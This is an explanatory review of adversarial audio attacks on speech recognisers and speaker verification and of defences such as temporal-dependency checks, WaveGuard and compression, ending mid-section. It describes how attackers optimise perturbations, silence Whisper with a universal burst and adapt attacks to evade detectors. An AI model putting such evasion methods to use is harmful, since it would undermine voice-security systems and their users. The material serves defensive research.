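# Why defences against adversarial speech attacks remain incomplete, and how more general ones might be built

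## How adversarial speech attacks work and what a defence must do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, while a person notices little or no difference. In speech, the input is a recording, and the change may make a speech recogniser, which turns speech into text, transcribe words that nobody spoke. It may also make a speaker verification system, which checks whether speakers are who they claim to be, accept an impostor. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the effect in image classifiers in 2013. In 2018, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner made DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, transcribe recordings as phrases they had chosen, and Felix Kreuk and colleagues deceived a speaker verification system.

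People now use their voices to unlock doors, place orders and prove their identity, so defences against adversarial speech attacks have become their own research field. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (Liu, Kapadia and Williamson, 2023) reviews both attacks and defences. It concludes that existing defences do not fully stop some known attacks, and that the field may need "a more general and stable defense".

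### From microphone to output

A microphone turns sound into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage thousands of times a second, commonly 16,000 for speech. A recording is therefore a long list of numbers, scaled here to lie between -1 and 1.

*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of earlier work on attacks and defences, describes what a typical recogniser does with that list. Pre-processing keeps the stretches that contain speech and filters out high frequencies. Feature extraction cuts the audio into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each frame to a few informative numbers. The most common method, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, measures the strength of each frequency, weights the frequencies roughly as the human ear does, takes logarithms and keeps the main components. A neural network takes these features and gives every character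 a probability in every frame. Finally, a decoder uses the probabilities to find a likely sequence of words. For the spoken word "lock", the network may give high probability to strings such as "llo-ockk", which the decoder turns into "lock".

Two newer recognisers depart from this scheme. Wav2vec 2.0 learns its own features from the raw samples. Whisper, a family of models from OpenAI, writes its transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and stops when it predicts an end marker.

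Speaker verification uses much the same front end but has no decoder. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the process into training, enrolment (when the system stores a feature vector for each user) and recognition. During recognition, according to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the system compares the new voice with the stored model of the claimed speaker and accepts it if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine users. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent, and a lower EER means a better system.

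An attacker can attack any point along this path. Liu and colleagues place imitation and replayed recordings at the voice itself, malware in the operating system, and ultrasonic commands at the microphone. Adversarial examples exploit the neural network further along. The attacker can change only the sound, however, so the change must survive filtering and feature extraction to reach the network.

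### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write f for the recogniser, x for the recording and y for the correct transcript. The loss L(f(x), y) is a number that grows as the model gives the correct transcript a lower probability. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the recording, looking for a change δ that solves one of two problems:

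- Untargeted attack: maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i.
- Targeted attack, with a chosen phrase t: minimise L(f(x + δ), t), subject to the same limit.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 0.001, the attacker may change each sample by at most a thousandth of the largest value the format can hold, which is 60 decibels below that value. Other versions of the problem limit the total energy of the change or add a penalty for loudness to the loss.

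Attackers can solve these problems because neural networks are differentiable. The gradient of the loss shows whether slightly raising or lowering each of the many thousands of audio samples would make the transcript worse. Projected gradient descent, the standard method, takes a small step in the direction that worsens the transcript, clips any sample whose change exceeds the budget, and repeats. Abdullah and colleagues note that the properties that make a network easy to train also make it easy to attack. The search can still fail if it gets stuck on a change that no small step improves.

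### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong transcript, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular phrase, which is much harder. Speaker verification only answers yes or no, so Lan and colleagues count every attack on it as targeted.

White-box attackers know the model's internals, including its weights, so they can compute gradients directly. Black-box attackers see at most the model's outputs. They can estimate the gradient by querying the system repeatedly, but Abdullah and colleagues estimate that this takes hundreds of thousands of queries for one recording, and services usually charge for each query. Liu and colleagues classify an attack by Rohan Taori and colleagues as black-box. It succeeded against DeepSpeech 35% of the time. Abdullah and colleagues call the same attack grey-box, because it needs the probabilities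 that the model assigns to its outputs, and commercial services often return only a transcript.

Most attackers compute a new δ for each recording. A universal attack uses the same δ for all recordings, so the attacker can prepare it in advance and use it on live speech. Liu and colleagues rated universal attacks a limited threat because all of them were untargeted.

The difficulty of an attack also depends on how the audio reaches the system. A file submitted directly arrives with the attacker's changes intact, while changes played through a loudspeaker have to survive echo, background noise and the microphone. Liu and colleagues report that commands Xuejing Yuan and colleagues hid in songs succeeded 100% of the time as files and 96% of the time when a loudspeaker played them from 1.5 metres away. Telephone lines add compression and lost packets. Lan and colleagues rank files as the easiest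 route for the attacker, then air, then telephone, and reverse the order for the defender. A defence that works on files has therefore passed the harder test, at least for attacks of this kind.

### Structure rather than loudness

Any speech recogniser makes more mistakes in noise, so an adversarial change might do no more harm than random noise of the same size. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tests this on an undefended recogniser, using 1,000 utterances from LibriSpeech, a public collection of read English speech. The experiment scaled each utterance so that its loudest sample reached full scale, then added random values drawn uniformly from the range -ε to ε to one copy. For another copy, it computed an untargeted white-box attack with the same ε, using 100 rounds of projected gradient descent.

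The measure is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of words substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. Because insertions count, it can exceed 100%. On the clean recordings, the WER was 5.25% for the base-size Whisper model and 3.94% for the base-size wav2vec 2.0.

| Budget ε | Whisper, random noise | Whisper, attack | wav2vec 2.0, random noise | wav2vec 2.0, attack |
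|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5.28% | 6.75% | 3.89% | 5.77% |
| 0.001 | 5.21% | 38.46% | 3.89% | 10.06% |
| 0.005 | 5.51% | 76.78% | 4.02% | 17.38% |
| 0.01 | 5.60% | 82.09% | 4.43% | 23.23% |
| 0.02 | 6.14% | 95.52% | 5.23% | 34.12% |

At ε = 0.001, random noise left Whisper's WER unchanged at 5.21%, while the attack raised it to 38.46%. The attack does more harm because the attacker has arranged the change to fit the model. It was also slightly louder than the noise, since evenly spread random values carry less energy than a change that sits at the limits of the budget, and the attacked recordings scored slightly lower on a standard measure of perceived quality (4.12 against 4.30, where clean speech scores 4.64). But loudness can't explain the gap, because random noise with twenty times the budget raised the WER to only 6.14% (bottom row).

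In the table, the quality score falls to about 1.6 at ε = 0.02 for both noise and attack, so a listener would certainly hear the change at that budget. Only the small budgets fit the definition of an adversarial example. The results also do not prove that wav2vec 2.0 is the safer design, because the attack maximised a different loss for each recogniser. The gap may partly reflect how well each loss approximates word errors.

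Training a recogniser on noisy speech makes it tolerant of the changes in the second and fourth columns, but the result means that this does not guarantee tolerance of those in the other two. A defence has to break up the structure of the change, or make the model insensitive to it, while keeping the speech intact.

### What counts as a defence, and the verdict of 2023

Liu and colleagues divide defences into detection-only and complete. A detection-only defence flags or rejects suspicious input but does not give the user the right output. A complete defence is meant to let the system give the right output even when the input has been attacked. Their list of papers has 43 entries under detection only and 16 under complete defence, though the sorting is loose in places. One method listed as a complete defence only detects attacks, by comparing transcripts.

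Rejecting a recording is reasonable when the request is to open a bank account. It does little for someone who depends on live captions, and it lets an attacker succeed if their only aim is to stop the system from working.

A low success rate for the attacker does not prove that a defence is complete either, because the transcript may still be unusable. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Nilaksh Das and colleagues passed attacked recordings through ordinary audio compression before recognition. The rate at which the attacker's phrase came out fell from 92.5% to zero. Without compression, the attack had raised WER from 36.9% to 128.7%. With the codec used in mobile telephony, WER on the attacked recordings was 66.6%, or about two errors for every three words. The same codec raised WER on clean recordings to 48.8%.

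The verdict in the survey's discussion has three parts, and each is narrower than a quick reading suggests.

1. Current complete defences cannot fully defend against "certain known attacks". This concerns complete defences only, and some attacks rather than all.
2. Many countermeasures are themselves deep neural networks, which leaves them open to adversarial attack. This applies to detectors as much as to complete defences.
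3. A more general and stable defence may be needed. Liu and colleagues hedge this point and define neither adjective.

The survey also says that most complete defences work only against known attacks, and that a modified model may fail against an unknown one. It says that detectors that learn from examples of attacks still need to improve on unseen attacks too.

Abdullah and colleagues support the second complaint, holding that a strong defence should not rely on machine learning at all. But whether a defence uses machine learning is probably the wrong test. An attacker needs usable information about how changing the recording alters the final output. A neural network provides this conveniently, but a conventional filter provides it too, so a defence can avoid neural networks entirely and still be easy to attack.

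Lan and colleagues rate a defence's generality as low if it resists only the attack whose examples were used to build it, medium if it also resists other attacks, and high if it was built without using any attack. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked examples, rates low or medium, while a filter applied to every recording rates high. But Lan and colleagues give the high rating on theoretical grounds, and a filter built without using any attack may still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

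A defence that cannot stop every attack can still make attacks harder. Abdullah and colleagues judge a defence by how many more resources the attacker needs and how much more audible distortion the attacker must add. Forcing the attacker to add enough distortion for a person to notice is useful because the attack depends on going unnoticed.

### Why the attacker must know the defence

Suppose a defence C processes each recording before the recogniser f receives it, so that the output becomes f(C(x)). The easy way to test C is with a non-adaptive attack, which computes δ against f alone, with C switched on only afterwards. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about C and maximises L(f(C(x + δ)), y), treating the defence and recogniser as one system. If the defence is a detector, an adaptive attacker looks for a change that both fools the recogniser and passes the detector.

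A non-adaptive test shows only that the defence disrupts a change designed for a different system. Many kinds of processing do that, because the change is finely fitted to one model. The test doesn't show whether a harmful change exists for the model and defence combined. Abdullah and colleagues and Lan and colleagues both treat success against non-adaptive attacks as the minimum for a workable defence. Keeping C secret is a weak substitute for withstanding adaptive attacks, since anyone can study a published method or a shipped product.

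The literature was slow to adopt this standard. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues tabulated five defences and recorded one, a method for telling human speakers from loudspeakers, as effective against adaptive attackers. Another had results only against non-adaptive attackers, and the papers on the other three contained no information on this point.

Adaptive tests can also mislead when a processing step has no useful gradient. Rounding is the simplest example. A tiny change in the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attacker's search stalls. The defence then looks strong, although it may have removed nothing harmful. For a fair test, the attacker needs a surrogate gradient to use in place of the missing one. A crude surrogate treats the step as if it left its input unchanged, and a better one replaces the rounding with a smooth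 approximation. If the step is random, the attacker also averages the gradient over many random draws.

Prescott and colleagues showed how much the surrogate matters when they tested neural codecs, which rebuild speech from a short list of learned codes. The settings that looked best under non-adaptive attack lost most of their advantage once the surrogate followed the codec's own arithmetic. The crude surrogate had made the defence look stronger than it was. A defence that survives one adaptive attack may therefore still fail against an attack that uses a stronger surrogate.

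### Do attacks carry over between recognisers?

This account may be too pessimistic, because white-box attacks need the model's weights, which the makers of commercial assistants keep secret. An outsider can instead train or download a substitute model, compute the change on that, and hope that it also works on the real system. Researchers call this transfer, and it often succeeds in image classification, even between quite different models.

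Abdullah and colleagues tested whether adversarial recordings transfer between speech recognisers under conditions that favoured the attacker. They trained nine DeepSpeech recognisers on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed that fixes the starting weights, and picked 98 recordings that all nine transcribed correctly. Using Carlini and Wagner's method, they computed 17,243 adversarial recordings for eleven target phrases such as "open the door". None produced its target phrase on another recogniser, even among that recogniser's ten most likely transcripts. The recordings also failed to transfer when the recognisers shared the same seed. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to small random variations in how graphics processors carry out training, which are enough to give each model its own decision boundaries. They made about 240,000 more recordings with a second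 method, projected gradient descent, and none of those transferred either.

They then made the task as easy as they could by targeting the transcript that the model already ranked second, which might be a near-miss such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". With this target, 6.5% of the low-distortion recordings and 40% of the high-distortion ones transferred. With the third-ranked transcript, the figures were 3.0% and 31%.

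They concluded from this that white-box attacks pose little threat to real products, and that defenders should concentrate on attacks already shown to work without access to the model, by which they meant signal-processing attacks. These exploit the feature extraction that many systems share, and they do transfer between systems. If this conclusion is right, most deployed systems will never face the white-box attacks in the table above.

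The experiment was large but covered one architecture and one training set. It also counted an attack as successful only if the recogniser output the exact phrase chosen, so a recording that made another recogniser output nonsense counted as a failure. Liu and colleagues report that an untargeted attack by Paarth Neekhara and colleagues did transfer. Its universal signal, computed against DeepSpeech, succeeded on 88% of recordings with DeepSpeech and on 63% with a recogniser of a different design.

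The most direct challenge came from *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022), whose second author had led the 2020 study. It examined recognisers that use self-supervised learning, which first learn general patterns from large amounts of speech without transcripts and then learn to transcribe. The researchers computed targeted changes for 85 utterances on two such models jointly, using a third to decide when to stop, and tested the altered recordings on twelve others. The changes were on average 30 decibels weaker than the speech.

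On six of the twelve models, the output matched between 50% and 81% of the attacker's target phrase. Two more, pretrained on different collections of speech, scored about 20%. The four without self-supervised pretraining scored between 6% and 8%, close to the earlier finding. These scores are one minus the WER between the output and the target phrase, which is a more lenient measure than the one from 2020 because it counts partial matches. A score of 50% means that the model transcribed about half of the target's words, not that half of all commands worked.

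In the untargeted figures, every self-supervised model in the test had a WER of 100% or more against the true words. The other four models had WERs between 63% and 91%, although three of them had error rates below 4% on clean speech. An attacker who only wants to ruin a transcript therefore seems more likely to succeed than the targeted results suggest, even against older kinds of recogniser.

To find the cause, Olivier and colleagues compared versions of wav2vec 2.0 with 60,000 hours of pretraining, 960 hours, or none. Changes computed on well-trained pretrained models transferred to other pretrained models with character-level success rates of 25 to 47%, and to models without pretraining at about 11% or less. Accuracy does not explain the gap, since a pretrained model with a WER of 11.1% was vulnerable and one trained from scratch with a WER of 11.3% was not. They argue that a targeted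 change transfers when two models rely on overlapping features, and that self-supervised training pushes different models towards the same features.

Whisper was not among their twelve, and later evidence on it weakens the case for optimism in a different way. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a 0.64-second burst of sound that makes Whisper predict its end marker at once and transcribe nothing. They place the burst before the speech and leave the speech unchanged. Across eight Whisper models, it silenced between 97.8% and 99.7% of recordings not used to compute it, while a random burst had no effect. The recordings it failed to silence were mostly long, and even those lost at least some of their words. The burst also worked on other collections of speech and when Whisper was translating.

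This attack is universal but also has a chosen outcome, an empty transcript, so the fact that earlier universal attacks were untargeted is no longer reassuring, as it was to Liu and colleagues. Raina and colleagues computed a separate burst for each model, so their attack is not evidence of transfer between recognisers in the sense of the 2020 dispute. Transfer is hardly necessary, though, because OpenAI has published Whisper's weights, and anyone who attacks a service built on an unmodified copy therefore has white-box access from the start.

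The 2026 measurements by Prescott and colleagues also assume full access to the recogniser, and both of their models are available for download. The measurements show how exposed such models are, but they don't test whether attacks transfer between models. The 2020 finding still looks sound for the case it tested, which was targeted phrases transferred between recognisers trained separately from scratch. It is much less reassuring for self-supervised models, for public ones, or against an attacker who will accept any wrong transcript. Where transfer fails, the protection comes from an accidental mismatch between two models. A company that replaces its recogniser with a pretrained one can lose that protection without changing its defence, so a white-box adaptive test remains the fairer measure of what the defence itself contributes.

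## Detecting attacks by comparing transcripts: temporal dependency and WaveGuard

An attacker fits an adversarial change closely to one recording and one recogniser, so small disturbances can stop it from working. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), which presented their attack on DeepSpeech, Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too weak to alter the transcript of ordinary speech was enough to remove the attacker's phrase.

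A defender can use this fragility to detect attacks by disturbing the recording, transcribing it again and checking whether the transcript changes. Two detection-only defences do this, the temporal dependency test by cutting the recording short and WaveGuard by degrading its sound. Neither trains an extra neural network, which seems to answer the complaint from 2023 that many countermeasures are open to attack themselves, but both rely on transcripts from the recogniser, which the attacker already knows how to fool.

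### Comparing half a recording with the whole

A speech recogniser should transcribe the first half of a genuine recording much the same way whether or not the second half follows. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, expected this not to hold for attacked recordings, because the attacker tunes the change so that the recording as a whole produces the target phrase. DeepSpeech also processes audio in both directions, so its output for an early frame depends partly on later ones.

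The temporal dependency test transcribes the whole recording, then separately transcribes only its opening portion, usually the first half. It cuts the end off the full transcript so that it is as long as the partial one, and computes the word error rate between them. If the error rate is high, the test flags the recording as adversarial.

In the experiments, the transcript of one genuine recording began "then good bye said the rats", and transcribing only the first half of the audio gave "then good bye said the raps". One word in six differs, probably because the cut clipped the last word. When an attack made DeepSpeech output "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", transcribing only the first half gave "he goes cancer", which has no word in common with "hey google please".

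Yang and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's method to attack 50 recordings from LibriSpeech and 50 from Common Voice, Mozilla's public speech collection. They scored the test by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked recording shows a larger mismatch than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The test scored 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. Keeping the first four-fifths of the recording and counting characters instead of words raised the score to as much as 0.969. A small neural network trained on attacked and genuine recordings scored only 0.712 and 0.645.

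The method needs recordings longer than one-second commands such as "stop", because half of such a recording contains too little speech to compare. Yang and colleagues did not test it on these commands.

Yang and colleagues tried adaptive attacks. Changing only the first half of the recording worked in 2% of cases, and attacking the two parts separately before joining them failed. A third attack optimised the whole recording and its first half together. When the detector also used the first half, this attack lowered the AUC to 0.607 for words and 0.518 for characters, which is close to guessing. Detection was better when the detector chose what fraction of the recording to use at random, between 0.2 and 0.8, with an AUC of 0.889 for words. But an attacker who prepared for three fractions at once lowered that to 0.785. Yang and colleagues still concluded that the randomised test was robust.

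### What a stronger adaptive attack did

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got past every one, even though almost all the original papers had included adaptive tests. The temporal dependency test was the only one of the thirteen that dealt with speech.

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that Yang and colleagues had placed no limit on how far the attacker could change the recording, yet the attack sometimes failed. With no limit, an attacker should always succeed, if only by drowning out the original speech, so the failures pointed to a weakness in the attack. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a problem in its implementation but could not check, because Yang and colleagues had not released the attack code.

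Their own attack followed nearly the same plan. It made the whole recording produce the target phrase, and made the first quarter, half and three-quarters produce the corresponding parts of it. Success at these three fractions carried over to those in between, so choosing the fraction at random gave little protection. Every recording produced the target phrase and passed the detector.

The detector made the attack only slightly louder. The median peak change rose from 41 without the detector to 46 with it, out of a 16-bit range of 65,536. On a scale from -1 to 1, that is an increase from about 0.0013 to 0.0014, or one decibel. The detector could do little more because an attacker can optimise against the transcript of half a recording as easily as against the transcript of the whole.

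This is the test that Liu and colleagues list as a complete defence, although it only flags recordings.

The temporal dependency check also seems to miss one attack even when the attacker knows nothing about it. The burst of sound that makes Whisper return no text comes before the speech, so the first half of the recording and the whole recording should both give empty transcripts, which match. A separate rule could catch this attack by flagging any recording that contains speech but yields no text.

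### How WaveGuard works

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, keep the full length of the recording and change its sound instead. As before, f is the recogniser and x the recording, and g is a fixed transformation that leaves speech understandable. The detector then works in four steps:

1. Transform the recording to obtain a degraded copy, g(x).
2. Transcribe both versions, giving f(x) and f(g(x)).
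3. Count the character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, and divide by the length of the longer transcript. The result lies between 0 and 1.
4. Flag the recording if the result exceeds a threshold.

In one example, the speaker said "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about", and the attack made DeepSpeech transcribe it as "browse to evil dot com". The transcript of the degraded copy matched the speaker's words almost exactly, so it differed from the attacker's phrase in nearly every character. This difference reveals the attack.

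Hussain and colleagues set the thresholds using a separate set of attacked and genuine recordings. For DeepSpeech, the thresholds range from 0.32 to 0.48 depending on the transformation, so roughly a third to a half of the characters can change before the detector flags a recording. The second transcription can run in parallel with the first. The transformation took between 0.001 and 0.78 seconds per recording, on a processor where DeepSpeech needed 2.54 seconds to transcribe one.

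In principle g can be any process that preserves speech, including a neural codec or the diffusion models used for purification. Hussain and colleagues compared five simpler options, three of which keep the original waveform and remove some of its detail:

- Quantisation rounds each sample to 6 bits, which leaves 64 possible values.
- Resampling reduces the recording from 16,000 samples a second to 6,000, then fills the gaps by interpolation.
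- Filtering turns down frequencies far above or below the middle of the recording's spectrum.

The remaining two discard the waveform and build a new one from a compact description of the speech. One uses a mel spectrogram, which records how strong the sound is over time in each of 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly as the human ear separates pitches. It contains no phase, the position of each wave within its cycle. To turn the spectrogram back into sound, WaveGuard estimates the phase and the detailed frequency strengths.

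Linear predictive coding (LPC) models the voice as a source, the vocal cords, whose sound passes through a filter, the vocal tract. It predicts each sample as a weighted sum of the p samples before it:

x(n) = a₁x(n-1) + a₂x(n-2) + ... + aₚx(n-p) + e(n)

Here e(n) is the prediction error. For each 25-millisecond window, LPC chooses the weights that minimise the average of e(n)². WaveGuard uses p = 20 and keeps only the weights, which reduces each window of 400 samples to 20 numbers. It then uses the formula to generate new speech, with random noise in place of e(n).

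### Results against attackers who do not know about the detector

Hussain and colleagues tested four attacks on 100 recordings from Common Voice. Every transformation reached an AUC of at least 0.99 against Carlini and Wagner's attack, and against an attack by Qin and colleagues that hides its changes under louder parts of the speech. A second attack by Qin and colleagues, designed to survive playback in a room, lowered the AUC only for quantisation, to 0.93.

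The fourth attack, an untargeted universal one, was harder to detect. The AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.97, and at the fixed thresholds the detectors classified 83% to 92% of recordings correctly. Hussain and colleagues explain that this attack distorts the original transcript instead of replacing it with a very different phrase, so the two transcripts are more similar.

Making the adversarial changes louder did not help attackers who ignored the detector. Hussain and colleagues computed changes against DeepSpeech alone and scaled them up to about a quarter of full range. The mel and LPC versions of WaveGuard still separated the altered audio from genuine speech with an AUC of 0.99, because the louder changes controlled the transcript made before WaveGuard transformed the audio but not the one made after.

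WaveGuard's thresholds can miss attacks that change only a small part of a sentence. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) show an attack that changes only the last word, from "joanna" to "marissa", in *ADAGIO*, a tool for demonstrating attacks and defences. Suppose an attacker turns "transfer fifty pounds to anna" into "transfer fifteen pounds to anna". If the degraded copy gives the true sentence, the transcripts differ by three edits in 31 characters, or about 10%. That is well below every threshold in WaveGuard, so the detector would raise no alarm even though the transformation had completely removed the attack. The targeted tests in *WaveGuard* used phrases unrelated to the speech, such as "hey google", which are the easiest to catch.

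### Results against adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker needs a single change to the audio that makes both transcripts, f(x) and f(g(x)), match the target phrase. Hussain and colleagues gave this attacker full knowledge of DeepSpeech and the transformation, including the seed that generates the random noise in LPC. They first limited the perturbation to about 0.015 on the scale from -1 to 1, then raised the limit for the two transformations that withstood the attack.

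The table gives the average peak change the attack made, and the loudness of that change relative to the speech. Without a detector, the attack needed a change of only 0.0025, at -45.3 decibels. The third column shows detection of Carlini and Wagner's original, non-adaptive attack.

| Transformation | Peak change, adaptive attack | AUC, non-adaptive attack | AUC, adaptive attack | Relative loudness, adaptive attack |
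|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.45 | -44.1 dB |
| Quantisation | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.11 | -36.7 dB |
| Resampling | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.31 | -32.7 dB |
| Mel, smallest budget | 0.015 | 1.00 | 0.97 | -29.4 dB |
| LPC, smallest budget | 0.015 | 1.00 | 0.94 | -29.4 dB |
| Mel, medium budget | 0.031 | 1.00 | 0.92 | -23.5 dB |
| LPC, medium budget | 0.031 | 1.00 | 0.77 | -23.5 dB |
| Mel, largest budget | 0.075 | 1.00 | 0.48 | -15.1 dB |
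| LPC, largest budget | 0.066 | 1.00 | 0.21 | -16.7 dB |

Filtering, quantisation and resampling all failed at the smallest attack budget. An AUC below 0.5 means that attacked recordings tended to have more consistent transcripts than genuine ones, the opposite of what the detector relies on. Filtering gave almost no protection, because the attacker needed a change barely louder than the one needed against an undefended recogniser.

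To defeat the mel and LPC versions, the attacker had to make the change about 30 decibels louder. At -15 decibels, the change's peak amplitude is nearly a fifth of the speech's. Hussain and colleagues compare this with -31 decibels, roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Such a loud change would be noticeable, but that matters only if someone is listening.

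At the smallest budget, the attack produced its exact phrase from the original recording only 34% of the time with mel and 43% with LPC, and never from the degraded copy. The high AUC scores in those rows therefore include many attacks that had already failed. The detector still helps the defender, because having to evade it made the recogniser harder to fool.

### Why the mel and LPC versions held up better

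Hussain and colleagues attribute the difference to what each transformation keeps. Quantisation, resampling and filtering keep much of the original waveform, so small changes can survive. A mel spectrogram keeps only the strength of the sound in broad frequency bands, and LPC keeps only the shape of its filter, which carries the phonetic content of speech. An attack that survives either process has to alter features that also help people recognise words, and this takes a larger change.

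But the resistance may also come from how hard the two processes are to optimise against. Hussain and colleagues first attacked LPC with the crude surrogate gradient, which ignores the transformation. The detector still classified every recording correctly when they raised the budget to about half of full range. When they wrote a version of LPC that supplied a proper gradient, the defence failed at a budget of 0.066.

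The two papers' results on quantisation differ for a similar reason. Yang and colleagues used 256-level quantisation as a complete defence, and their adaptive attack on Common Voice needed a change at -9.5 decibels. Hussain and colleagues used a coarser version with 64 levels, and their attack needed only -36.7 decibels. Yang and colleagues' attack altered samples by whole multiples of the rounding step, although a smaller change is enough to move a sample across a rounding boundary. The breaking points in the table therefore show how much change was enough for one attack, and a better attack may need less.

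Hussain and colleagues suggest that defences based on transforming the input may work better for speech than for images, because an attack on speech has to control a whole sequence of characters in both the original and transformed recordings, while an attack on an image classifier only has to change one label. This reasoning applies to attackers who want a particular long phrase. They did not run adaptive tests with untargeted attacks, which could succeed with any wrong transcript that both recordings share.

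Newer attacks may further weaken the case for mel reconstruction. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that changes speech features and then generates the recording with a vocoder, a program that turns such features into sound. Recordings designed to cause errors in one size of Whisper also caused errors in other sizes, in tests that included adversarial training and preprocessing defences. In one configuration, the WER reached 75.43%, compared with 5.47% for people who transcribed the attacked audio by hand.

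The implication for WaveGuard is indirect, because a detector compares two transcripts while a preprocessing defence uses only one. But a change made in the features may survive reconstruction from features better than one made sample by sample. If the original and reconstructed audio then give the same wrong transcript, there is no mismatch to detect.

### Compression as a complete defence

A system can also use the same kind of transformation to recover the right words, by acting on the transcript of the degraded copy instead of comparing it with the transcript of the original. Audio compression is an obvious candidate, since MP3 discards sounds that people are unlikely to hear, and speech codecs such as AMR, Speex and Opus keep mainly what is needed to reproduce a voice.

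In the compression experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, Das and colleagues tested MP3 alongside AMR, the mobile telephone codec. MP3 also blocked every targeted attack. It harmed clean speech less than AMR did (a WER of 40.0%, compared with 48.8%) but left more errors in attacked speech (78.0%, compared with 66.6%).

These attacks were non-adaptive. Das and colleagues said that an adaptive version was too slow and often failed to find a solution. But Carlini and Wagner had already reported in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that attacks could survive MP3 with about 15 decibels more distortion. They used the crude surrogate, which works better for MP3 than it did for LPC.

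Other simple transformations were also incomplete defences. Yang and colleagues tested quantisation, resampling and median smoothing, which replaces each sample with the median of its neighbours. Adaptive attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, although attackers had to make their changes to the audio 12 to 26 decibels louder.

Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020), in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*, measured how much MP3 compression reduces the errors caused by an untargeted attack. They computed the attack on speech features and converted the result back into sound. For a recogniser trained on uncompressed speech, heavy MP3 compression lowered the character error rate on the attacked recordings from 62.2% to 57.4%. Without any attack, the rate was 17.8%. For three recognisers trained on MP3 speech, compression lowered the rate on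 attacked recordings by between 5 and 7 percentage points.

The paper reports larger relative reductions of about 19% to 21%, but it calculates them by comparing compressed sound with the attacked features before their conversion into sound. The conversion alone accounts for more than half of the reduction.

Andronic and colleagues also found that MP3 compression makes ordinary noise more harmful. With very faint low-frequency noise in the background, compression raised the character error rate from 17.9% to 25.3%. This 7.4-point increase on nearly clean speech outweighs the 4.8-point improvement on attacked speech, since most recordings that a system receives are genuine.

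*aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) tests compression with the roles reversed. A website adds adversarial changes to a spoken puzzle so that an automated solver mistranscribes it, and the solver compresses the audio to try to remove them. MP3, AAC, Speex and Opus all did little to reduce the WER, although MP3 did best.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Compression gave better results as a detector in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*. Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018) used a system that recognises single spoken words, and flagged a recording if compression changed the recognised word. Speex caught 88.5% of attacked recordings, and 93.7% of its alarms were correct. MP3 caught 70.7%, with the same share of correct alarms. A majority vote among six transformations caught 88.1%, and 96.1% of its alarms were correct. The study covered one attack and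 did not test an adaptive version of it.

The share of correct alarms depends on how common attacks are, and Rajaratnam and colleagues used 1,800 attacked and 1,800 genuine recordings. In real use, nearly every command is genuine. Suppose a voice assistant receives 1,000,000 commands, of which 10 are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%:

- Attacks caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, so 9 or 10.
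- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 = about 10,000.

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is a real attack. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. The Speex results imply false alarms on about 6% of genuine recordings, so in the same setting that detector would raise about 60,000 false alarms while catching 9 attacks.

WaveGuard looks better on this measure. Hussain and colleagues report that it caught nearly all non-adaptive targeted attacks of two kinds without any false alarms. But they tested it on only 100 genuine recordings, and a detector that wrongly flags up to 3% of genuine recordings could plausibly raise no false alarms in a sample that small. Showing with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 genuine recordings with no false alarms.

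How much false alarms matter depends on what the system does next. A bank could easily ask customers to repeat one payment command in a hundred, but it could not have staff investigate 10,000 alarms to find ten attacks. Genuine commands would probably be rejected most often when people speak in noisy places or have accents the recogniser handles badly, because both detectors flag unstable transcripts. Noise makes genuine transcripts unstable too. In experiments by Andronic and colleagues, MP3 compression raised the character error rate from 32.7% to 51.2% when the speech contained moderate white noise.

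## Training speaker recognition on attacks and compressing its features

Adversarial training changes the recogniser itself, unlike a detector that compares transcripts. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Adversarial training is therefore a complete defence, and it adds no computation when the system is in use.

In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues argued that adversarial training would not be effective for audio. Two years later, a large study of speaker recognition reported good results with it, especially when the system also compressed the features it extracts from each recording.

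### One optimisation inside another

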